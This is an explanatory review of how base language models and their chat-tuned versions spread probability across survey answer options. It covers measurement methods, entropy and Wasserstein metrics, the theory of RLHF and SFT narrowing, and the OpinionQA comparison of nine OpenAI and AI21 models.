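# Opinion spread in pretrained base models and their chat-tuned versions

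## Base models, tuned models and how opinion spread is measured

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To find out which opinions a model reproduces, researchers often give it the same multiple-choice questions that pollsters give to people, and compare the answers. People disagree, so their answers are spread over the options. For example, 40% might pick the first option and 35% the second. The shares for all the options make up the answer distribution. A model also has an answer distribution, because it assigns some probability to each option, and this distribution can be narrower or wider than the human one.

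Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) note in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* that chat assistants tend to spread their answers too narrowly, putting most of their probability on a few options. Some of this error may have been present before chat tuning. Finding out how much requires comparing the same model before and after tuning, and the result depends a good deal on the method used to read off the answers and the measure used to score them.

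### What each stage of training produces

To pretrain a base model, the developer runs a vast collection of websites, books and other text through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to each token that actually came next. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) describe a base model as a text prediction engine in their guide for the European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of downloadable models. Any information a base model contains about public opinion comes from training it to predict text that people wrote.

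Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, a tuned model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model as it stood at every stage. The two main versions of Olmo 3 both went through these steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model trains on example prompts with finished answers. This is still next-token prediction, but now on the text of a helpful reply.
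2. Preference tuning. The model trains on judgements of which answer is better. Olmo 3 uses DPO (direct preference optimization), which works directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The older method, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), typically first trains a separate model to predict human ratings and then trains the language model to earn high ones.
3. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts problems, for instance in mathematics or code, a program checks the results, and the training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely.

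Post-training is short compared with training the base model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the base model took about 47 days and everything after took about nine. Other developers arrange the stages differently. According to NVIDIA, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for its V4 family with SFT and reinforcement learning, then merges them into one by distillation (training one model to imitate others). "Tuned" therefore covers several different treatments, so the stage matters when a study names it.

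The line between base and tuned models is also blurred. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's "midtraining", a stage of 100 billion tokens before post-training begins. With older commercial models, outsiders often could not tell whether a base model had seen such data. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, class AI21 Labs' j1-grande as a base model but warn that it may have had some instruction tuning. If a base model has already seen assistant-style text, comparing it with its tuned version will probably understate the effect of such text on opinion spread.

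### Reading an answer distribution off a model

A base model continues text rather than replying to it as a chat model does, so it might follow a bare survey question with a second question or a paragraph about the survey. Researchers therefore give the base model a prompt that looks like a questionnaire page and stops where the answer belongs. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, ends its base-model prompts with the word "Answer" and an opening bracket, so that the likely continuation is a letter.

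The usual procedure comes from Santurkar and colleagues. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, use it in this form:

1. Write out the question, list the options underneath with the letters A, B, C and D, and finish with "Answer:".
2. Run the model and record the probability it assigns to each of the four letters as the next token.
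3. Ignore all other tokens and divide each letter's probability by the sum of the four, so that the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the four answer letters get probabilities of 0.36, 0.315, 0.135 and 0.09. These sum to 0.90 because the model puts the other 0.10 on tokens that are not answers. Dividing each by 0.90 gives 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%. If the survey lets people refuse to answer, Santurkar and colleagues leave that option out of the calculation and compare refusals separately.

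The third step can hide a problem, because a model that puts only 5% of its probability on the letters will still produce a normal-looking distribution. Hu and colleagues checked for this and found that even a very small base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, put as much as 98% of its probability on the permitted letters. With OpenAI's closed models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens, so they had to assume a value for any missing letter. A model may also favor the letter A regardless of which answer it labels, so some studies average over many orderings of the options.

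The first alternative is sampling, in which the researcher has the model answer the same question many times and counts the answers. When the whole answer is one letter and the sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the share of each answer converges on its token probability, so sampling is just a slower way to get the same result. It is more useful when the model writes several sentences or a long chain of reasoning before answering, because the first token is then not the answer letter. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) draws five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. Five answers can only produce shares in steps of 20%. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, and any value below 1 sharpens them, so part of the narrowness in a sampled distribution can come from the sampling settings. At 0.7, a model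 whose own distribution was 40/35/15/10 would produce answers at about 45/37/11/6.

Meister and colleagues use a variant in which the model writes 30 answers in a single reply. This requires some ability to follow instructions, and they left out smaller models because those struggled with it.

The second alternative is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. For tuned models, this usually gives the closest match to people. Meister and colleagues tested the tuned model GPT-4 on three sets of questions, stating in the prompt which group it should answer for (known as steering). They scored it by its average distance from the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. GPT-4's token probabilities scored 0.550, its strings of 30 answers 0.278 and its stated percentages 0.229. Giving every option equal probability would have scored 0.363.

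A simpler test used a biased coin. The prompt gave the coin's probability of heads, so the model didn't have to estimate it. The model's token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" were still far from the given probabilities, but the percentages it stated and the strings of 30 flips it wrote were much closer.

A tuned model can describe a spread of opinion that its own answers don't show. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) calls a model's token probabilities its behavior distribution and its stated percentages its knowledge distribution. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioral science tasks, models that did well when sampled mostly also did well when stating percentages. Some models trained specifically on behavioral data were exceptions, including Centaur-70B, which came second when sampled and last when stating percentages.

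Hu and colleagues measure base models by token probabilities and tuned models by stated percentages, so that each gets the method that suits it. This is sensible for finding the best simulator of a population, but it makes it hard to isolate what tuning does to the spread of a model's answers, because the model and the method change together. They also tried token probabilities on tuned models, and every one did much worse, in many cases far worse than assigning equal probability to every option. Studies that measure both kinds of model the same way give better evidence of the effect of training itself.

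### Width, direction and distance

Entropy measures how widely answers are spread across the options. For shares p₁ to pₖ, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 0 when one option has the entire share and reaches its maximum, log k, when all k options have equal shares. Dividing by log k gives normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and allows comparisons between questions with different numbers of options. A model is underdispersed if its entropy is below that of the human answers to the same question, and overdispersed if it is above.

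Entropy doesn't depend on which options are popular. Comparing the options that models and people favor requires a measure of distance between their distributions, and three such measures are common.

- Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It equals the fraction of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it is the distance behind the GPT-4 scores above.
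- Jensen-Shannon distance starts from the average M of the two distributions P and Q. One takes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from M, for P the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ), then averages the two values and takes the square root. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 to 1. Some papers skip the square root and report the "divergence". Using M avoids a flaw in the plain Kullback-Leibler divergence of the human answers from the model's, which is infinite whenever a model gives zero probability to something that people do choose.
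- 1-Wasserstein distance counts how far answers have to move as well as how many. Moving 10% of the answers from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" costs 0.1, and moving them three places to "not at all" costs 0.3.

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because survey options usually have an order. Under total variation, if everyone answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be as wrong as one that always answered "not at all". They number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and place a closing option like "neither" at the average of the others. Their score for a question with N options is 1 − W/(N−1), where W is the Wasserstein distance, so a perfect match scores 1 and the worst possible match scores 0.

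In an invented question with four ordered options, people's answers split 40/35/15/10 percent. A model resembling a base model gives 30/27/23/20, and one resembling a tuned model gives 97/2/1/0. The uniform baseline represents a respondent with no opinion and gives each option 25%. The last row lists the human percentages in reverse order, 10/15/35/40.

| Answerer | Shares (%) | Normalized entropy | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | 1 − W/3 |
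|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40/35/15/10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base-like model | 30/27/23/20 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Tuned-like model | 97/2/1/0 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Uniform baseline | 25/25/25/25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Reversed answers | 10/15/35/40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

When the options are ordered, the Wasserstein distance is easy to calculate by hand from running totals of the shares, added from the left. These totals are 40, 75 and 90 percent for people and 30, 57 and 80 percent for the base-like model. The gaps are 10, 18 and 10 percentage points, which sum to 0.38. Dividing by 3 gives about 0.13, and subtracting that from 1 gives the score of 0.87.

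The uniform baseline scores better than the tuned-like model on all three distances, even though the tuned-like model correctly identifies the public's most popular option and the baseline gives every option equal probability. A good score is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about opinion. The base-like model's 0.87 is only about 30% of the way from the uniform baseline's 0.82 to a perfect match.

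Hu and colleagues build this check into their score, which is 100 × (1 − the model's total variation ÷ the uniform baseline's). On the invented question, the base-like model would score 28 and the tuned-like model −128. In practice they divide by the baseline's average over a whole dataset, because the baseline's total variation is zero on a question where people split evenly. Of the 45 real models they tested, ten scored below zero, including both base and tuned models.

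The reversed answers have exactly the right width but favor the wrong options. Width and direction are separate faults, and a single distance combines them. The tuned-like model has the right favorite but is much too narrow, while the base-like model has all four options in the right order but is slightly too wide. The measures weight these faults differently, so total variation ranks the reversed answers ahead of the tuned-like model and the Wasserstein score ranks them behind it.

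Rescaling a model's token probabilities with a temperature changes the width of its answer distribution but keeps the ranking of the options, which helps separate errors of width from errors of direction. When Meister and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, the distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273, below the uniform baseline's 0.363. A large part of GPT-4's error was therefore in width, and its probabilities did contain information about direction. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, a tuned model from Meta, the distance only fell from 0.495 to 0.469. That result is hard to interpret, because enough flattening would bring any model to the uniform baseline, and this rescaling evidently stopped well short of that.

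A model's answers could also have the right spread on average but the same spread on every question, even though people nearly agree on some questions and split evenly on others. Distributional calibration is a stricter standard because it requires the model's answers to match the human distribution on each question, both in how spread out they are and in which way they lean.

### Which models can be compared in pairs

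Comparing a model before and after tuning requires the base model's checkpoint, the parameters saved at the end of pretraining, and not all developers publish it. The August 2026 version of the European Open Source AI Index lists a base model for Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma, IBM's Granite, the Swiss Apertus and Olmo, among many others. The index's page on *Mistral Large 3*, a French model with 675 billion parameters, links to public base weights. DeepSeek offers both V4-Flash-Base and the tuned V4-Flash for download.

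A few developers also publish intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can see at which stage the spread changes. Olmo 3 is one example. Another is K2 Horizon, a set of six models of up to 375 billion parameters that the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released in September 2026, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

Base versions of many leading models are unavailable or unidentified. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, and the index lists the base model as "unspecified" for OpenAI's downloadable GPT OSS, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba did publish base versions of the older Qwen2.5 models, which Hu and colleagues tested, but Ettinger and colleagues note that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 has no released base. Evidence comparing base and tuned versions therefore comes mostly from open models,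 many of them small or a few years old, and from some early OpenAI models such as davinci, which Santurkar and colleagues could test beside its tuned successors.

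## What theory predicts about spread before and after tuning

Pretraining and post-training optimize different quantities, and knowing them is enough to predict roughly how varied each model's answers should be. A base model's answers should be about as varied as those in its training text. Preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning should usually reduce that variety.

### Why a base model should be well spread

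Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to each next token in the training text. Suppose a yes-or-no question appears in the text many times, and 55% of the writers answer yes. If the model gives "yes" probability q, its average loss on the answer is −0.55 log q − 0.45 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.55. More generally, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out, cross-entropy equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the data from the model plus a constant. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the text.

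Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply this to opinions. If random internet users have answered a question many times in the training text, cross-entropy training pushes the model to give each answer as often as they did. They add that overfitting or hints about the answer in the surrounding text could disturb the match.

The loss penalizes some errors in spread more than others. On the 55/45 question, the lowest possible loss is 0.688 (with natural logarithms). A 50/50 answer gives a loss of 0.693, barely more, while 98.5/1.5 gives 1.90. Training therefore strongly discourages dropping an answer that many people give, but only weakly discourages being slightly too even on a divisive question. On a question where writers split 90/10, the minimum is 0.325, and 50/50 gives a higher loss (0.693) than 98.5/1.5 (0.434).

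No real model reaches the minimum loss, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect good calibration anyway. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on all of them would reduce the loss. This correction is simple enough that the model should have learned it during pretraining. In the paper's tests on factual and mathematical questions, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated.

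This kind of calibration is weaker than distributional calibration because it pools many questions. Suppose answers split 90/10 on half of all questions and 10/90 on the other half, and a model can't tell which is which. Its loss is lowest if it predicts 50/50 every time. It is then 50% confident and right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated in the pooled sense, but its predicted spread is too wide on every question.

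Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a bound on how much a model's spread of answers to a single question can differ from the human spread. They measure spread by the collision probability, the chance that two independently drawn answers are the same. The model's collision probability can differ from the human one by at most the square root of the KL divergence of the human answers from the model's. For the invented four-option question in the previous section, people have a collision probability of 0.315 and the base-like model 0.256. The KL divergence is 0.072, so the bound allows a gap of 0.27, while the actual gap is 0.06. The bound is loose, and it depends on the model's loss on the survey question itself, for which a low average loss over the whole web is weak evidence.

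Long answers, unlike single-letter ones, also let errors build up, because a model that writes several sentences feeds its own small errors back into its input. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that the entropy of base models' text rises above the human level as the text gets longer. For prose, the paper's fitted trend implies that this excess is only about 11% smaller in a model ten times larger.

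### Where the argument can fail

The cross-entropy argument applies to the people who wrote the training text, whereas pollsters want to know about the public. Sorensen and colleagues limit their claim to internet users, but even that is too broad, because training counts pieces of text, so someone who posts every day counts many times. If the text splits 70/30 and the public 55/45, a perfect base model will answer 70/30. The error is mainly in which way opinion leans and how far, but it also changes the spread. Here normalized entropy falls from 0.99 for the public to 0.88 for the model, and it would rise if writers were more evenly divided than the public.

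The question format can also distort the spread. Much of the text that has lettered options followed by "Answer:" probably comes from exams and quizzes, where one option is correct. On such questions, the letter probabilities describe how likely each option is to be correct, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that they are often well calibrated. A 55/45 split would then mean that the first option is correct on about 55% of similar questions, not that 55% of people would choose it. If a model treats a survey as an exam, its spread will be wrong because it reflects uncertainty about an answer key. The spread will be too narrow if one option sounds like the textbook answer, and close to even if none does, since answer keys presumably use all the letters about equally often.

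A third difficulty is that a bare question doesn't specify who is answering. A pollster asks a known population, such as American adults, but the same words in a prompt could come from an Indian web forum, a questionnaire from the 1990s or a novel. The model's best prediction is an average over these possible respondents, and the entropy of an average is never lower than the average entropy of its parts. For example, a country that splits 80/20 and one that splits 30/70 average to 55/45, a wider spread than either. This averaging is harmless when the mixture matches the polled population, but if it includes people outside that population, the predicted answers will usually be too wide and may also lean the wrong way.

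So there are several reasons a base model could spread probability too evenly across answers, and fewer reasons it could concentrate probability too narrowly. The near-certainty typical of tuned models would be surprising in a base model unless it predicted answers as if the survey were an exam.

### How preference tuning reweights the answers

RLHF rewards answers that raters are likely to prefer and penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) the tuned model's probability and r(y) the reward. RLHF then maximizes

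Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the sum of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)). A larger β means a weaker penalty and therefore more pressure from the reward. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use this notation, while many other papers use β for the penalty itself, which is the inverse. DPO aims at the same objective.

The optimum takes three steps to find:

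1. Multiply the objective by β, which doesn't move the maximum. It becomes Σ π(y) [βr(y) + log π₀(y) − log π(y)].
2. Define π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then βr(y) + log π₀(y) equals log π\*(y) + log Z.
3. Substitute this, and the objective becomes log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*). Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best π is therefore π\*.

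The ideal tuned model is the starting distribution multiplied by exp(β × reward) and renormalized. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The starting model has usually been through SFT already, so any narrowing from that stage carries over.

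Tuning multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(β × reward gap). The table applies this to a 55/45 starting split and a reward gap of 1. A standard reward model would learn a gap of 1 if raters chose one answer over the other 73% of the time.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Shares if the reward favors the 55% answer (%) | Normalized entropy | Shares if the reward favors the 45% answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
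| 0.2 | 1.2 | 60/40 | 0.97 | 50/50 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 77/23 | 0.78 | 31/69 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 14/86 |
| 4 | 55 | 98.5/1.5 | 0.11 | 2/98 |

Because the effect is exponential, moderate pressure can nearly eliminate an answer that started with almost half the probability. In a more extreme example from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), a reward gap of just 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³ at a commonly used setting, equivalent to β = 1,000 here. Tuning can also widen a distribution, as the last column shows. A slight push toward the less popular answer evens out the shares, and a stronger push reverses them.

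Representative raters would not solve this. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that even a perfect reward model leaves a distortion, because opinion enters the formula twice, through the starting model and through the reward. If the starting model and the raters both split 55/45, the tuned model will answer 60/40 at β = 1 and 73/27 at β = 4. At β = 1, the result matches the raters only if the starting model is uniform. The raters are also not a representative sample of the public. Korbak and colleagues note that most RLHF studies had recruited crowdworkers only from the United States, or from there and Southeast Asia.

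Raters may also prefer familiar answers. Skobelev and colleagues cite Zhang and others (2025), who found that annotators tend to favor answers to which base models assign higher probability, even among equally correct ones. If the reward rises with log π₀(y), the formula raises every starting probability to a power above 1 and renormalizes, which is the same as lowering the temperature and so narrows the distribution.

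Hu and colleagues explain the difference between base and tuned models by the direction of the KL divergence that training minimizes. Pretraining minimizes the divergence of the data from the model, which is "mass-covering" because it heavily penalizes giving very low probability to an answer that people give. RLHF minimizes the divergence of the model from a target, which is "mode-seeking" because a model can score fairly well by concentrating on one peak. If people split 55/45 on a question and a model splits 98.5/1.5, the first divergence is 1.21 and the second is 0.52.

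But both divergences are zero when the two distributions match, so GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual explanation misses the main cause. The two directions lead to different results when the model is too simple to fit the target, as when one fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, but a language model can easily represent any split between a few letters. On this account, its answers are narrow because the rewards and the weak penalty make the target π\* itself narrow. This seems the better explanation for survey answers, and it implies that even a perfect optimizer would not reduce the narrowing.

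### Why supervised fine-tuning sharpens too

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the narrowing has to come from the data. Dierking and colleagues point out that when each prompt has one target answer, the loss is lowest if the model gives that answer a probability of 1.

This happens even if the targets come from a fair sample of people. If a developer trains a model to fit one randomly chosen person's answer to the 55/45 question exactly, the model will always give that answer, even though the shares averaged over many such models would be 55/45. Skobelev and colleagues call this effect variance and separate it from the model's average error. Variance always adds concentration, but the average error can work against it, for example if the model starts out too even, so SFT on a small sample can leave a model too narrow or too wide. With enough different human answers, the same loss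 should bring the spread back toward the human level.

The example replies in assistant training data are mostly written in the voice of one helpful assistant. A model tuned on them learns to answer as that single character, which probably removes much of the spread that came from averaging over possible respondents.

An experiment by Dierking and colleagues suggests that such sharpening spreads easily beyond the training questions. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on two-option questions about everyday decisions, where the target answer always favored the same side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. Well before finishing the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions, including questions on topics absent from training. The training was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary SFT should have a weaker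 effect.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes an ideal optimizer that can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. Real training stops early and changes parameters that all prompts share. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the target is distorted. Preference data also probably contain few survey questions, so the reward model largely extrapolates the reward for an opinion from other comparisons.

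If the reward treats two answers as equal, the ratio of their shares stays the same at every β, so a 55/45 split remains 55/45. With four options at 40/35/15/10, a reward that favors the first two equally would push the shares toward 53/47/0/0, which narrows the overall spread but keeps the ratio between the first two. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code does not directly reward opinions, so the formula predicts no change in them except through spillover.

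These predictions depend on the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reward maximization itself creates the pressure toward one outcome, and that the penalty only opposes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, any answer to which the starting model gives nonzero probability keeps some. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-rewarded answer, even if raters prefer it by only 51% to 49%. If several answers tie for the top reward, every split among them is equally good, and the theory doesn't predict which split will result.

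### Predictions that the evidence can test

1. Base models should rarely drop an answer that many people give. On divisive questions they should be too even more often than too narrow.
2. If a base model has learned how people answer each question, its entropy should rise and fall with human disagreement. If it is guessing at an answer key or can't tell the questions apart, its entropy will be unrelated to that disagreement, and perhaps much the same everywhere.
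3. When researchers reorder the options, a learned opinion should move with its wording. A share that stays with the letter A comes from the format.
4. Telling a base model who is answering should remove the extra width that comes from averaging over possible respondents, provided the model has learned how that group answers.
5. Tuning should narrow answers most where the example replies or the reward favor one side. If it only sharpens, the options keep their order and one temperature setting for all questions would restore the starting model's answers. If the tuned model has a different favorite, the training also changed the direction of its opinions.

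## The OpinionQA comparison: how far base models are from the public

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues gave nine language models the questions from a series of American opinion polls. Their best-known result is that most of the tuned models were further from public opinion than the base models. But the base models were already further from it than any of the 60 demographic groups in the polls.

Newer models long ago replaced all nine models in the test. OpenAI shut down its six on January 4, 2024, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, so outsiders can no longer rerun the comparison on them. The results still matter because later work started from them, and some of the less-cited figures in the appendix are as informative as the main scores.

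### The polls and the models

The OpinionQA dataset has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. Between about 2,500 and 10,200 members of Pew's American Trends Panel answered each poll. The panel has about 10,000 people, recruited by mail from a random sample of US addresses. The topics include guns, privacy, race and trust in science. Pew asked, for example, whether the government should run a single health insurance system and whether organic vegetables are healthier.

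Santurkar and colleagues edited the questions as little as they could. They gave the model one question at a time, so they rewrote questions that referred back to earlier ones and dropped those whose wording depended on a person's previous answer. They then calculated the human answer distribution for each question, using Pew's weights to correct for sampling bias, both for all respondents and for 60 groups defined by 12 traits, such as age, income, religion and party.

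The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and ranged from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. Four were base models: ada, davinci, j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The paper groups the other five as "human feedback-tuned", but they were trained differently. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on replies that people wrote and model outputs that raters scored highly. Only text-davinci-003 went through full RLHF, with a separate reward model, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains.

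These models also don't form clean pairs of a base model and its tuned version. The closest is AI21's j1-grande and its tuned version, j1-grande-v2-beta, though it is uncertain whether j1-grande was purely a base model. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which started from code-davinci-002. OpenAI lists code-davinci-002 as a base model, but Santurkar and colleagues did not test it. Their comparison of davinci with text-davinci-003 therefore mixes the effect of tuning with that of a different starting model.

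To measure each model's default opinions, they gave it the bare question, with no description of a respondent, and read off the letter probabilities. The representativeness score of a model m is the average, over all questions q in the set Q, of the Wasserstein score from the first section:

R(m) = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − W(D_m(q), D_O(q)) / (N_q − 1)]

Here D_m(q) is the model's answer distribution, D_O(q) is that of all respondents, and N_q is the number of options, not counting refusal. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.80 means the model is off by 20 percentage points. On a question with four ordered options, the same score means the model's answers would have to move an average of 0.6 places along the scale to match people's. Researchers still use the formula; *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, applies it to public opinion in Asia.

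### What the models scored

Santurkar and colleagues ran the whole test twice, first with the answer options in Pew's order and then with each question's options shuffled into a random order that was the same for every model. The shuffled scores below compare each model with all respondents, while the original-order scores compare it with US citizens, who are the great majority of respondents. The choice of group makes little difference, because in the shuffled run a model's scores for the two groups differ by at most 0.002. The last column shows the average probability of the "Refused" option.

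| Model | Parameters | Training | Original order | Shuffled once | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 350 million | Base | 0.823 | 0.814 | 17.1 |
| davinci | 175 billion | Base | 0.790 | 0.804 | 13.7 |
| j1-grande | 17 billion | Base | 0.812 | 0.809 | 21.2 |
| j1-jumbo | 178 billion | Base | 0.814 | 0.805 | 13.2 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 17 billion | Tuned on instructions | 0.802 | 0.801 | 13.1 |
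| text-ada-001 | Not stated | Tuned, stage not stated | 0.707 | 0.656 | 16.4 |
| text-davinci-001 | 175 billion | SFT | 0.714 | 0.666 | 1.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 175 billion | SFT | 0.762 | 0.710 | 3.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | RLHF | 0.700 | 0.682 | 2.0 |

With shuffled options, the four base models score between 0.80 and 0.81, while OpenAI's four tuned models score between 0.66 and 0.71. AI21's tuned model scores 0.80, almost the same as its base model, so tuning doesn't always make a model less representative by this measure. The drop can also occur without reinforcement learning, since text-davinci-001 was tuned only with SFT and scored lower than text-davinci-003 in the shuffled run. This fits the theoretical expectation that SFT on one assistant's replies can also narrow a model's answers.

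Shuffling the answer options was a robustness check. Santurkar and colleagues report that it caused a small drop for all models and didn't change their relative ranking. The division between OpenAI's tuned models and the rest held, but one score rose and the ranking did change. Scores fell by 0.02 to 0.05 for OpenAI's tuned models and by 0.01 or less for the others, except davinci, which rose by about 0.01. text-davinci-003 scored lowest of all nine models in Pew's order, but scored above both text-ada-001 and text-davinci-001 after shuffling. Santurkar and colleagues partly attribute the drop to Pew's respondents having seen the options in their natural order, which affects how people answer. It isn't obvious why that would lower the scores of OpenAI's tuned models so much more.

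Shuffling the answers once also can't remove a model's bias toward a particular letter, because it only moves the extra probability to a different answer on each question. Removing the bias requires averaging over many answer orders for each question, which considerably changes the results for base models.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the order for some models. On 500 questions that often divide the groups, Santurkar and colleagues added an instruction to choose one option and a dummy example, which contained no opinion, just placeholders such as "Option 1" and the answer C. Davinci's score rose from 0.793 to 0.852, and the score of AI21's tuned model rose from 0.804 to 0.853, the best of the nine. Text-davinci-003 slipped from 0.699 to 0.684. With the new prompt, base models are still closer to the public than OpenAI's tuned models, and the gap is wider. But these opinion-free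 additions removed more than a quarter of davinci's distance from the public, so the score without them is a poor guide to how much of that distance comes from pretraining.

### Two human yardsticks

A score of 0.81 is hard to judge without a human comparison. Santurkar and colleagues used the same formula to calculate how close each of the 60 groups is to the public as a whole. Every group, even the least representative, was closer to the public than any of the models.

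This comparison slightly favors the human groups, because each group is part of the public and pulls the overall average toward itself. That helps large groups such as women or citizens, but it does very little for small ones such as Hindus or Orthodox Christians, which also scored higher than every model. If a base model answered like any of these groups, it should have scored higher than it did.

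The second yardstick is the agreement between groups known for disagreeing. Most models were about as close to the public as Democrats and Republicans are to each other on climate change, or as agnostic and Orthodox people are on abortion. The comparison covers both base and tuned models, so a gap this large existed even without chat tuning.

The party comparison is only a rough one, because a model's score is an average over all 1,498 questions, whereas the agreement between the parties is for one contentious topic. The gaps may also differ in kind. Democrats and Republicans favor different answers on climate change, but a base model could be equally far from the public only because it spreads its answers too evenly. Santurkar and colleagues also warn against using the score as a target, since a model that matched the public exactly would reproduce the public's biases.

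The scores show how much of the misfit comes before tuning only if tuning adds to an error that is already there. In the shuffled run, davinci's distance from a perfect match is 0.196 and text-davinci-001's is 0.334, so the base model's error is about 59% of the tuned model's. For AI21's pair the figure is 96%. But if the base model's answers are too evenly spread and the tuned model's are too narrow, tuning has replaced one error with another, and these percentages are a poor measure of what the tuned model inherited. Deciding between these possibilities requires looking at how spread out each model's answers are.

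### How text-davinci-003 collapsed onto single answers

The model with full RLHF, text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option. For instance, its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues contrast this with human groups, whose members disagree to some extent even when the group has a clear leaning.

Sometimes two answers kept nearly all the probability. In the paper's worked example, text-davinci-003 is told to answer as a Democrat and asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The model assigns about 55% probability to "a great deal" and 45% to "a fair amount". The other two options, "not too much" and "not at all", together get about two in a million. A reward that scores the first two answers about equally and the other two lower would produce this pattern.

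Answers this narrow limit the score even when the model picks well. On the invented question from the first section, people split 40/35/15/10. A model that put all its probability on the public's favorite would score 0.68, and the most it could score with any single option is 0.75. So text-davinci-003's overall 0.68 to 0.70 is roughly what we might expect from a model that often picks a popular answer and gives the others no probability.

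Santurkar and colleagues therefore tested whether the model was unrepresentative or was only giving the most common view of some group. They sharpened each group's answers with a temperature of 0.001, which puts nearly all the weight on the group's most popular option. Then they compared the models with both the original and the sharpened answers of different ideological groups on contentious topics.

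In the invented question, sharpening changes the human answers to 100/0/0/0. The tuned-like model, at 97/2/1/0, scores 0.70 against the original answers and 0.99 against the sharpened ones. The base-like model, at 30/27/23/20, drops from 0.87 to 0.56. A narrow model that picks the most common human answer will always do well on this test, so the informative result is whose most common answers it matches.

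text-davinci-003 was the only model whose answers concentrated on the most common answers of particular groups, in this case liberals and moderates. If we compared only the most common answers, it would seem to represent Democrats very well, even though it had lost the disagreement among them. Much of its mismatch with the public therefore comes from its answers being too narrowly spread, but they also shift toward the groups examined in a later section. The test can't show whether tuning amplified leanings that the base model, code-davinci-002, already had or introduced new ones, because it compares text-davinci-003 with sharpened human answers rather than sharpened answers from the base model.

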